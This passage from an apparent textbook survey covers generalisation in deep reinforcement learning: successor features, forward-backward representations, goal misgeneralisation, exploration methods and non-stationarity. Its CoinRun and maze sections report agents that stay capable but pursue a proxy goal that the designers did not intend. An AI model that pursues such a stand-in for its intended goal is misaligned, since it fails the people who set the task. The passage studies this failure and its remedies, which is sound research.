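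Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, bound the loss in such cases. Let $r$ be the new reward, $r_i$ a reward that the features can express, ideally the one closest to $r$, and $r_j$ the reward of an old task. For a policy $\pi$ built by generalised policy improvement,

$$\|Q^* - Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r - r_i\|_\infty + \min_j \|r_i - r_j\|_\infty + \epsilon\Big)$$

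The double bars mean the largest difference over all states and actions. The loss can come from a reward that the features can't express, from a lack of training on similar tasks, or from errors in the estimated values.

If the features approximate the reward to within 0.1 at every step and there are no other errors, the bound is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is a fifth of the highest possible value either way. In the simulation lemma, by contrast, the share of that value lost to a small change in dynamics can grow with the horizon. But if the error in approximating the reward reaches 0.5 in even one state, however rarely the robot visits it, the bound is at least the highest possible value and guarantees nothing.

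Barreto, Borsa and colleagues use the rewards of several training tasks as the features, so an engineer doesn't have to invent them. The agent can then express any new reward that is a weighted sum of the training rewards. In a 3D environment seen through a first-person camera, this gave very good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately. One training task that rewarded medicine would let the delivery robot express the medicine reward.

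### Training without rewards

Forward-backward representations are the best-known kind of behaviour foundation model, an agent that learns many behaviours from recorded movement, without rewards, and gets its task later. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. After training, the agent has to perform well on any reward function with no further learning or planning.

The method starts from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s^+)$, the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in a future state $s^+$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the value of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there:

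$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s^+} r(s^+)\, M^\pi(s,a,s^+)$$

A table of $M$ would need an entry for every pair of states, so the method learns two networks whose product approximates it. The forward network $F$ encodes where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B$ encodes the state it may reach:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+)$$

Here $\rho(s^+)$ is the share of the recorded data in state $s^+$, and $z$ is a list of numbers called the task vector. Substituting this product into the formula for $Q$ gives

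$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)B(s)\big]$$

There is no reward during training, so the algorithm draws task vectors at random. For each one, the policy $\pi_z$ learns to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and the two networks learn to predict where that policy will spend its time. Jeen and colleagues drew half of their task vectors uniformly from the surface of a sphere and made the other half by passing recorded states through $B$.

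To set a task, the engineer labels recorded states, typically at most 10,000, with the new reward and averages $r(s)B(s)$ over them. The agent then uses the resulting $z$ in its policy without changing either network.

Suppose the data cover four rooms equally, and $B$ has one entry for each room, which is 1 when the robot is there and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 in the archive gives a task vector with 0.25 in the archive's entry and 0 elsewhere. The archive's entry in $F$ is the expected time there divided by 0.25, so the product of $F$ and the task vector is the expected time itself. Adding a reward of −1 in the canteen puts −0.25 in the canteen's entry, and the product becomes the expected time in the archive minus the expected time in the canteen.

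A real building has too many states for this. Jeen and colleagues used 50 numbers, so $B$ has to compress the states, and it misrepresents rewards that depend on the lost details. Missing features are therefore still a problem, although the algorithm now learns the features itself.

Estimating successor measures may be more complicated than necessary. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) instead learns features by predicting the encoding of the next state. Training on this prediction alone makes the encodings of different states collapse together, but a simple penalty that keeps the features distinct prevents this. The resulting agents were competitive with those that estimate successor measures.

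### Poor data and unreliable sensors

A forward-backward agent can learn only from the behaviour recorded in its dataset. Jeen's thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, finds that when the dataset is small or repetitive, the agent overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. In a maze where the highest possible return was 1,000, the predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and less varied, while the policies performed badly.

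Jeen's conservative methods lower the estimated values of actions missing from the data. In one demonstration, he removed every leftward movement from the dataset and asked for separate policies to reach two goals. The standard agent reached neither, while the conservative one pieced together routes to both from the remaining movements. The advantage of the conservative methods grew as the dataset shrank. None of the agents consistently improved on its initial performance after 250,000 further steps of fine-tuning in the environment.

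Jeen, Bewley and Cullen then studied agents that don't receive the full state. An unreliable observation given to $F$ can make the agent misjudge where its actions lead, while one given to $B$ can make it compute the wrong task vector and pursue the wrong task, even though the engineer's labels are correct.

They tested three simulated robots on four tasks each, either adding noise to the observations or blanking them 20% of the time. The standard agent scored less than half as much as an agent that saw the full state in five of the six combinations of robot and observation fault. Adding a recurrent network that summarised the last 32 observations and actions raised the four-legged robot's score with blanked observations from 117 to 673, close to the 729 it got with the full state. Memory did not help the simulated cheetah, whose score fell from 182 to 173 with blanking and from 213 to 150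 with noise.

Another experiment changed both the reward and the dynamics. The agents trained on reward-free recordings of robots whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values. They then had to perform tasks on robots with 1.0 or 2.0 times the usual values, without being told which.

| Robot | Mass and damping at test | Standard agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1.0× | 476 | 453 |
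| Cheetah | 2.0× | 369 | 586 |
| Four-legged robot | 1.0× | 551 | 767 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.0× | 333 | 704 |
| Two-legged walker | 1.0× | 637 | 635 |
| Two-legged walker | 2.0× | 316 | 478 |

Within the training range, memory made a clear difference only for the four-legged robot. Outside that range, memory raised all three scores, though the cheetah's score varied a lot between runs. At double mass and damping, the agent with memory beat agents trained on recordings from those dynamics on two of the robots. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the heavier robots had explored too little to provide good recordings. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the point in training with the best average across tasks.

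### When the same task needs different routes

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin and colleagues found a much worse failure. They trained forward-backward agents on recordings from many mazes whose doors and walls were in different places. From the same spot, with the same goal, an agent may need to go left in one maze and right in another. But $F$ receives only the state, action and task vector, so it averages the two futures, and the resulting policy can be wrong in both. In two of their environments, the standard agent did no better than random actions.

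The standard agent may have coped with a robot of ordinary mass in the previous experiment because one way of walking can work for many masses, as in Benad and colleagues' overlapping tasks. But no single turn works for two mazes with doors on opposite sides.

Their first remedy, Belief-FB, infers the context with a transformer that takes a set of recorded transitions without rewards, ignores their order, and summarises the dynamics in a vector $h$. $F$ takes $h$ as input along with $z$. $B$ stays the same for all contexts, because giving it $h$ made performance worse. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training task vectors from a region around $h$. Different dynamics then use different parts of the space of task vectors, so they interfere less.

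For comparison, Bobrin and colleagues gave another agent a label identifying each training environment. The table shows scores in training contexts first, then in unseen ones.

| Agent | Point moving through mazes | Ant walking in wind | Robot arm, varying friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.20 → 0.10 | 390 → 250 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| With environment labels | 0.92 → 0.08 | 780 → 50 | 0.95 → 0.00 |
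| Belief-FB | 0.76 → 0.45 | 680 → 550 | 0.60 → 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 → 0.55 | 740 → 640 | 0.70 → 0.55 |

The agent given labels performed best in training and worst at test. A label such as "maze 7" distinguishes the training mazes perfectly but carries no information about where the doors are in a new maze. A summary of recent movement does carry such information, because similar dynamics produce similar movement. In the wind task, the summaries lay almost on a circle, with positions that matched the wind's direction, and the summaries for the four unseen directions fell in the right places.

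At test, the agent first needs one reward-free recording of random exploration, and it performed poorly when this recording was shorter than a full 100-step episode. If the exploration happens before the scored episode, the method stretches the definition of zero-shot generalisation. Random movement might also miss the one door that matters in a large building. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of altered dynamics and that the method only handles rewards the learned features can express.

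### The coin that moved

The robot could work out the weights from the trolley rewards because A and B held different mixtures of letters and parcels. If every trolley had held equal numbers of each, the robot could not have told whether it earned points for letters, parcels or both. It would have done well in training under any of these assumptions, but might then have failed on the first trolley with only letters.

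Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues had used to test regularisation. The agent starts at the left of each level and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so running to the end of the level also earned the reward. At test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

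In CMDP terms, only the initial state changed, and the reward function stayed the same. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same return in training, and the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable in the new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. This differs from a failure caused by lack of skill, such as falling into the first pit.

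The success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past coins it didn't happen to touch, so its small lead could come from dying less often.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic and policy separately. The critic, which estimates future return, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the policy continued through the wall in all 114 episodes where the agent reached it. The critic and policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting the critic might not have corrected the policy.

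In a maze, a similar agent learned to collect a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it picked the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both "yellow things" and "lines", so even a perfect learner couldn't have known which the designers wanted.

Telling the agent its goal may not remove the ambiguity. If the archive was at the end of the corridor in every training building, the delivery robot can still learn that "go to the archive" means "go to the end of the corridor". A forward-backward agent has the same difficulty if the states labelled with rewards never distinguish the archive from the end of the corridor.

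### How many levels have to tell the goals apart?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere at test. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues let a piece of cheese appear in a growing region around one corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

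*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the true goal from the substitute may not be enough. Suppose the best possible average return is 1, and training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of it. If only 1% of training levels separate the two goals, a policy that fails in all of them can still average 0.99, so training may stop there. If nearly all levels after deployment separate the goals, that policy will fail in almost every level.

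They propose training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret in a level $\theta$ is the return that the policy $\pi$ misses:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so a training algorithm that selects high-regret levels will keep presenting those. An algorithm that selected levels with the lowest return could instead choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy gets a return of 0 in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Regret there is also 0, so an algorithm that selects for high regret avoids them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible is also close to optimal under any mixture of the levels considered.

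In tests on three grid worlds, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal in two of the worlds until about 10% of training levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, and in the third until about 1% did. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels made this distinction. The most advanced method, which also edited levels and was given the best possible return in each, succeeded in all three worlds even at the lowest positive share tested, 0.001%.

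The best possible return in a level is rarely known, so in practice the algorithm estimates it from the highest return the agent has achieved there. If the agent has never done well in a level, its regret looks small and the algorithm neglects that level. This happened in a world where agents collect keys to open chests, and the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The methods also can't select levels that never appear in training unless their edits can create them, and they need the reward to be correct in those rare levels.

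*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the test levels but receives no rewards there. The agent reportedly learned to go for the coin, but this is not zero-shot generalisation because it trained on the test levels.

### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's earlier tasks can also influence which goal it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others on one object and then another. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

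The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so neither preference can be assumed to hold generally.

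After training on a second goal, agents still placed some value on features of the first, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value red and learn little about rings. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent pursued in a new maze.

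Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone, using a simple model of how strongly an agent values each feature and how training changes those values. The model also worked for kinds of training sequence that they hadn't used to fit it. However, they tested it on only a few colours and shapes, and they knew in advance which features could matter.

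## How do exploration and exploitation affect generalisation?

An agent learns only from the places it visits and the actions it tries, which depend partly on its own choices. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best so far, and explores when it tries another to see what happens. In training, exploration determines what the agent learns about. At test time, exploration can help the agent identify the current context, but every exploratory step now counts towards the return.

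### Knowing more than the best route

If the test environment is the same as the training one, an agent can stop exploring once it has found the best policy. The delivery robot needs only the north corridor if it always starts at the loading bay, but it may need the south one if it starts somewhere else.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this situation on a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. At test, it started in a third corner. The agents stored their estimates in a table, so they couldn't generalise from one square to another. All of them learned the best training route. Those that explored by sometimes acting at random did poorly from the new corner, even at the best setting, where 90% of their actions were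 random. Others, which favoured actions they had rarely tried, reliably found the best route from there. They chose the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return, $t$ the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ the weight on exploration. After 10,000 steps, an action tried four times gets a bonus of $1.52c$, and one tried 400 times gets $0.15c$.

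A similar experiment changed the dynamics by adding wind at test time, which pushed the agent two squares off course with a probability of 40%. As before, the agents that had favoured actions they had rarely tried did best. The wind could only push them into squares they could have visited in training, and they had already learned the way to the goal from there. But exploring dry floors would not teach the delivery robot how far it skids on a wet one.

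### Explore-Go

Exploration can also help in states that the agent could not have visited during training. *Explore-Go* illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid where an agent starts at the tip of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. If the best move is always down on blue and left on red, an agent can succeed by using the colour and ignoring its position, but it then has no reliable way to act on a white background.

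The grid also has direct links between the tips of neighbouring arms. An agent that wanders before heading for the centre will therefore see every arm paired with every colour, so the colour no longer predicts the right move. This has much the same effect as recolouring the training images, but the engineer doesn't have to know in advance that colour is irrelevant.

Explore-Go builds this wandering into training. At the start of each episode, an exploration policy that ignores rewards controls the agent for a random number of steps, up to a fixed limit. The main policy then takes over and trains only on what follows, as if the episode had started there. On the cross, using up to eight of these steps slowed learning but greatly improved performance on white backgrounds. Ordinary PPO learned all four training contexts but did not generalise consistently.

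On Procgen, Explore-Go made no significant difference to test scores in 11 of the 16 games. It may have improved scores in three and lowered them in two. In those three games, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that barely moves ends up in new situations. The researchers suspect that their exploration policy was too weak to reach interesting states in the other games.

### Does wider coverage cause the gain?

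Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much an agent explored during training. The agent trained from 40 starting states and had to reach a goal in a grid of four small rooms joined by doorways. It was a deep Q-network, which stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. Its probability of acting at random fell from 1 to 0.01, over the first 50,000 steps in the least exploratory version and over all 500,000 steps in the most exploratory.

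The agent had similar training scores with shorter and longer exploration, but longer exploration led it to act optimally in more of the reachable states. It also did better from 40 new positions in familiar layouts and in 40 tests with unfamiliar layouts, which it could not have reached in training.

Weltevrede and colleagues then kept the exploration schedule fixed and changed how the agent sampled from its buffer. Ordinary sampling draws most often from the places the agent visits most, so they compared it with sampling every recorded state-action pair equally often. With ordinary sampling, test scores began to fall after exploration ended, because more and more of the data came from the best routes, but with even sampling they kept rising. Because only the sampling changed, this is better evidence that varied training data help. However, sampling evenly also gives the network more practice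 in estimating the value of rarely visited states, so the gain could come from more accurate estimates as well as from wider coverage.

An exploring agent struggles to estimate values accurately because it estimates an action's value from the immediate reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value. If the delivery robot looks into a side room once and leaves, its estimate for that room depends on actions it has never tried there. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* measured this error in a four-room grid. Adding a small share of random transitions to the buffer barely affected training scores and slightly improved test scores, but made the value estimates less accurate.

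The same study compared Explore-Go with agents that explored at several rates throughout training. Those agents tried more states and actions than Explore-Go, but had larger value errors and did worse in 200 unreachable test contexts. Raising the exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 also produced more varied data without making the estimates more accurate, and the agents still generalised worse than Explore-Go. Explore-Go's main policy has to reach the goal from each unfamiliar state, so the agent observes the consequences of that policy's actions there. The researchers caution that these results don't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of coverage.

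Other experiments also suggest that accuracy matters. In Jiang and colleagues' small grid, agents with equally crude random exploration generalised better when they learned from whole episodes instead of single steps, probably because information about the reward reached rarely visited squares sooner. They still did worse than agents that favoured rarely tried actions. In Bono and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, agents trained without noise usually did as well as those trained with it, or better, when coverage was similar. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) improved generalisation without increasing coverage. Wider coverage therefore seems to be one cause of better generalisation, but it isn't always necessary, and it isn't enough if the agent learns wrong values in the extra states.

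Exploration can improve generalisation in two ways. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, the agent had learned the right action for squares it had visited. Weltevrede and colleagues found that the network's representation also matters. They froze the early layers of trained agents, reset the later layers, and briefly retrained them on near-optimal routes alone. The agents largely recovered their earlier test performance, including the advantage of agents that had explored for longer. The early layers had apparently learned to represent states in a way that also worked for unfamiliar layouts.

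### EDE explores where its estimates disagree

An agent can't count its visits to every state in a video game, because it may never see the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), instead guides exploration by the disagreement between several networks. The networks share an image encoder, and each predicts the distribution of possible returns for every action as a list of quantiles, which run from low returns to high ones.

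Suppose three networks each predict two equally likely returns. For one action, all three predict 0 or 10. They agree that the outcome is a gamble, and more visits won't change that. For another action, the first network predicts 2 in both cases, the second predicts 5 and the third predicts 8. At least two of them must be wrong, so more experience should help. EDE measures only this disagreement:

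$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is network $i$'s prediction of quantile $j$, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average over the $M$ networks. The result is 0 for the gamble and 6 for the other action. Both actions have an estimated return of 5, but the agent adds a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ to each estimate, so it tries the second action.

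This distinction matters in a family of environments because the same screen can lead to different returns in different contexts. A bonus for every kind of uncertainty would keep sending the agent back to such screens. When Jiang and colleagues used such a bonus, test scores fell significantly.

EDE's median test score on Procgen was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the agent it builds on. The table compares EDE's test scores in seven of the 16 games with those of PPO and IDAAC, an invariance method that hides from the policy how much of the episode has passed.

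| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Of the 16 games, EDE clearly beat PPO in five and clearly lost to it in five. Jiang and colleagues note that EDE failed to train in some games, so its low scores there don't show that exploration harms generalisation. They also tuned EDE on BigFish alone, whereas IDAAC's settings varied by game. EDE's high scores don't clearly show that exploration helps generalisation either, because better exploration can raise test scores just by helping the agent learn the training levels faster. With five networks, EDE ran about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

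### When to try the uncertain arm

After training, exploration is worthwhile only if the agent can make up for the reward it gives up within the same episode. Suppose a machine has three arms. On half of all machines, arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0, and on the other half these rewards are swapped. Arm C always gives 0.8. The agent has $H$ pulls and doesn't know which kind of machine it has.

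Pulling C every time earns $0.8H$. The alternative is to pull A first, then stay with it if it pays and switch to B if it doesn't. This earns $H$ on half the machines and $H-1$ on the other half, an average of $H - 0.5$. Probing is better when

$$H - 0.5 > 0.8H, \quad\text{that is, when } H > 2.5.$$

With two pulls, always pulling C earns 1.6 and probing averages 1.5. With three, the totals are 2.4 and 2.5, so probing is better from three pulls on. Pulling C gives no information about A or B, so an agent that always chooses the highest expected immediate reward never learns which of them gives a reward of 1.

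### Why memorised actions fail

Now suppose that every machine displays a serial number, and the agent trains on ten machines with ten pulls each. Because the number identifies the machine, the agent can learn which arm pays on each one, and it then needs no other information to choose correctly. But it can't tell from a new machine's number which arm pays.

| Policy | Average return, training machines | Average return, new machines |
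|---|---|---|
| Memorises the paying arm for each number | 10 | 5 |
| Always pulls C | 8 | 8 |
| Pulls A, then switches to B if A pays 0 | 9.5 on a balanced set | 9.5 |

On a new machine, the memorising policy picks A or B and stays with that choice, earning either 10 or 0. It has the best possible training score but the worst test score. Training for reward discourages probing, because an agent that has memorised the answer wastes a pull whenever it checks.

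Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a general account of this problem. A limited number of training contexts leaves the agent uncertain about how a new one works, even if it can see the full state. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision process with a partly hidden state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, the aim is to find

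$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

where $p(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ gives the probability of each decision process that is still plausible after training, and $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in it. Ordinary training maximises the return on the training contexts alone.

Hidden gravity causes a different kind of uncertainty, because a robot that can't sense gravity still has to infer it, even after training on a million values. Training on more contexts can remove epistemic uncertainty, provided the agent can learn a rule from them. For example, if A always paid on machines with even serial numbers, an agent that had trained on enough machines could learn this and would no longer need to probe.

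A memorised action can also fail repeatedly. Suppose the delivery robot meets four closed doors, only one of which opens. A policy that always picks the same door for the same image either succeeds on the first attempt or never does. Picking at random takes four attempts on average, and remembering which doors have failed reduces the average to 2.5. In training, the memorising robot picked the right door every time, so it never had to learn what to do after a failure.

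### VariBAD

An ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible context, update it after each step, and weigh the reward from an action against the value of what it might reveal. With the three arms, it only needs to track the probability that A gives a reward, which starts at 0.5 and becomes 0 or 1 after one pull of A. For a robot with unknown friction, load and destination, the exact calculation is impractical.

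VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, approximates it with neural networks. An encoder reads the episode so far, including rewards, and describes the context by a short list of numbers $m$, with a mean and a spread for each. A decoder then uses $m$ to predict the next states and rewards for the whole episode, including steps that haven't happened yet. At step $t$, the two networks train to maximise

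$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H}\mid m)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is the history up to step $t$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over $m$, and $p$ is the decoder's prediction. The first term favours accurate predictions. The second discourages the encoder from changing its estimate more than the new evidence justifies.

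The policy receives both the mean and the spread of the context estimate, so it can act differently when the context is uncertain. It trains on the total return, so it can learn to give up immediate reward for information that increases later reward. By contrast, RMA's walking policy trained with the correct physical settings, so nothing in training encouraged it to probe for them. The lack of probing does little harm on a walking robot because ordinary steps already provide a lot of information about friction and load.

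VariBAD still needs varied training contexts. If it trained on only the ten numbered machines, it could maximise its reward by memorising them, as any other agent could.

How much an agent needs to probe depends on what has changed. In Smirnov and colleagues' Wind environment, the agent's position soon revealed the context, so deliberate probing could add little information. But a changed destination can require a long search from desk to desk. The 100 steps of random exploration that Bobrin and colleagues' maze agents needed would also greatly reduce the return if they counted towards it.

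### ExpGen

ExpGen, the method in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), trains several policies to maximise reward and a separate one to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, if enough of the reward-maximising policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploratory policy for a while, which may bring it to a state where the others agree again. The idea is that a policy for exploring is harder to memorise than a route to one reward. For example, an agent can explore any maze by following the walls.

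The method is designed for games where invariance has helped little. In Maze, where an agent gets 10 points for finding the cheese, IDAAC's test score was 5.6, barely above PPO's 5.5. In the ExpGen experiments, where PPO trained for twice as long, it scored 9.45 on its training mazes. An agent can't solve a new maze just by ignoring irrelevant features, because the right route depends on the walls, which differ in every maze.

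ExpGen combined with IDAAC had the best test results on Maze, Heist and Jumper and roughly matched the other methods elsewhere. On Heist, some of the gain may come from better training, since ExpGen scored 9.62 on the training levels and PPO scored 7.97. On Maze, their training scores were close, at 9.71 and 9.45, so better generalisation is a more likely explanation. Exploration may also lower training scores in some games. On BigFish, ExpGen without IDAAC scored 5.95 on the training levels, compared with 14.24 for PPO.

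ExpGen's agent explores when its policies disagree, without weighing the downside of a probe against its benefit. On a new three-arm machine, policies that had memorised different serial numbers would probably disagree, so the agent would start exploring. If those policies respond only to the serial number, they will still disagree after arm A has paid out, and the agent will keep exploring. ExpGen is better suited to mazes, where exploring changes what the agent sees. The policies can also agree on the wrong behaviour. If they have all learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level instead of looking for the coin, the agent won't explore.

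### When a probe can do damage

In the three-arm example, a wrong guess wastes one pull. If pulling the wrong arm instead breaks something and subtracts 5 points, probing averages $H - 3$ and beats arm C only from 16 pulls on. With 20 pulls, probing averages 17 and C earns 16, but probing earns only 14 on the half of the machines where the first guess is wrong. An engineer would therefore probe to maximise the average score but choose C to maximise the worst-case score. If a wrong pull ends the episode, probing averages at most $0.5H$ and never beats C, however long the episode.

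A safer test can change the answer. If the agent can use one pull for an inspection that gives no reward but reveals the right arm, it earns $H - 1$ on every machine. This beats C when there are six or more pulls, even if a wrong guess would be fatal. Similarly, the delivery robot could tap its brakes on a straight, empty stretch of corridor instead of waiting until the top of the stairs to find out that the floor is wet.

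VariBAD can learn to prefer the inspection if its training contexts include the damage and the reward reflects it. ExpGen's exploratory policy does not use the reward. It may learn to avoid accidents that end the episode, because they also end its exploration, but nothing in its training discourages damage that only lowers the reward. Explore-Go's exploration phase does not use rewards either. In a simulator this wastes only computing time, but a physical robot trained this way could damage itself or the building.

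## How does non-stationarity affect generalisation?

Non-stationarity, or change over time, can mean a change in the training data or in the environment itself. The delivery robot's data change as it learns, even though the building stays the same. At the start of training it wanders around the loading bay, so most of its data come from there. Once it has learned to reach reception, most of its data come from the corridors. The environment itself changes if, for example, a floor gets wet halfway through a delivery. Changing data can harm generalisation even if no environment ever changes.

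### Why training data change in a fixed environment

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) describe three sources of change. As the policy improves, the agent visits different states. The true value of each state also changes, because it is the return the agent can expect under its current policy. If the robot's chance of delivering its parcel from a given corridor rises from 20% to 90%, the corridor's value rises from 0.2 to 0.9, without discounting. Finally, the network learns values partly from its own estimates for later states, so its targets change whenever those estimates do, even if the policy stays the same.

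These changes die down as the policy settles. To test whether they leave lasting damage, Igl and colleagues used image classification, because altering a reinforcement learning agent's data would also have altered how it explored. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they either started with a fraction of the images and gradually added the rest, or started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them. The wrong labels either stayed the same until corrected or changed at random on every pass. The last 1,500 passes always used the full, correctly labelled set.

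| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that kept changing | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A growing set of images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Starting with few images raised the test error by more than half, and the 1,500 passes on good data didn't undo this. An engineer who looked only at the training error would not have noticed a problem, because the networks all ended up fitting the training images almost perfectly. The growing set is also the closest match to a robot that first sees only the loading bay.

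### Copying the policy into a fresh network

Igl and colleagues' method, Iterated Relearning (ITER), copies the trained policy into a new network, a process called distillation. If training instead restarted with an untrained network once the data had settled, the new policy would act much as the first one did early in training, and the data would change again.

The agent first trains as usual. A second network, with random starting weights, then learns to reproduce the first network's action probabilities and value estimates on the agent's current data. The second network replaces the first, training continues, and the process repeats. The copying part of the loss is

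$$\alpha_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\big] + \alpha_V\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}})^2\big]$$

where $\pi$ is each network's policy, $V$ its value estimate, and the two weights $\alpha$ shrink to zero during each round of copying. The new network also learns from the recorded rewards, and performance was worse without this. Both networks can train on the same batches, so ITER needs more computation but no extra experience. The old network is still changing while the new one copies it, but much less than it did early in training.

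In the image experiment, new networks trained on the old networks' answers for the training images, instead of the true labels, regained the test accuracy that the old ones had lost. Igl and colleagues then added ITER to PPO and trained agents on 500 levels of each of six Procgen games. ITER raised the average score on new levels. Both training and test scores rose in BigFish, but only the test score rose in Climber, which points to better generalisation there and not just faster learning.

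ITER was tested on Procgen games chosen for their large generalisation gap, so its average gain may not be typical of Procgen. Some of that gain may also have come from distillation itself, which can improve test accuracy even when the data never changes, because the old network's probabilities are easier to learn from than plain correct answers.

ITER also helped in two grid puzzles, crossing a series of rooms and moving boxes onto targets. The agents received a symbolic map, so these tests involved new layouts more than new appearances. But training and test layouts came from the same very large set, so the results mostly show how quickly the agents learned.

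### Half-useful features do the most harm

Suppose the doors near the loading bay all have handles on the left, and the robot learns to recognise doors by that feature. In the rest of the building, most doors have left-hand handles but some don't. The network may keep the old feature and learn the exceptions one by one, instead of learning what a door looks like. It then does well in the training building and badly in a new one. Igl and colleagues call features kept in this way "legacy features".

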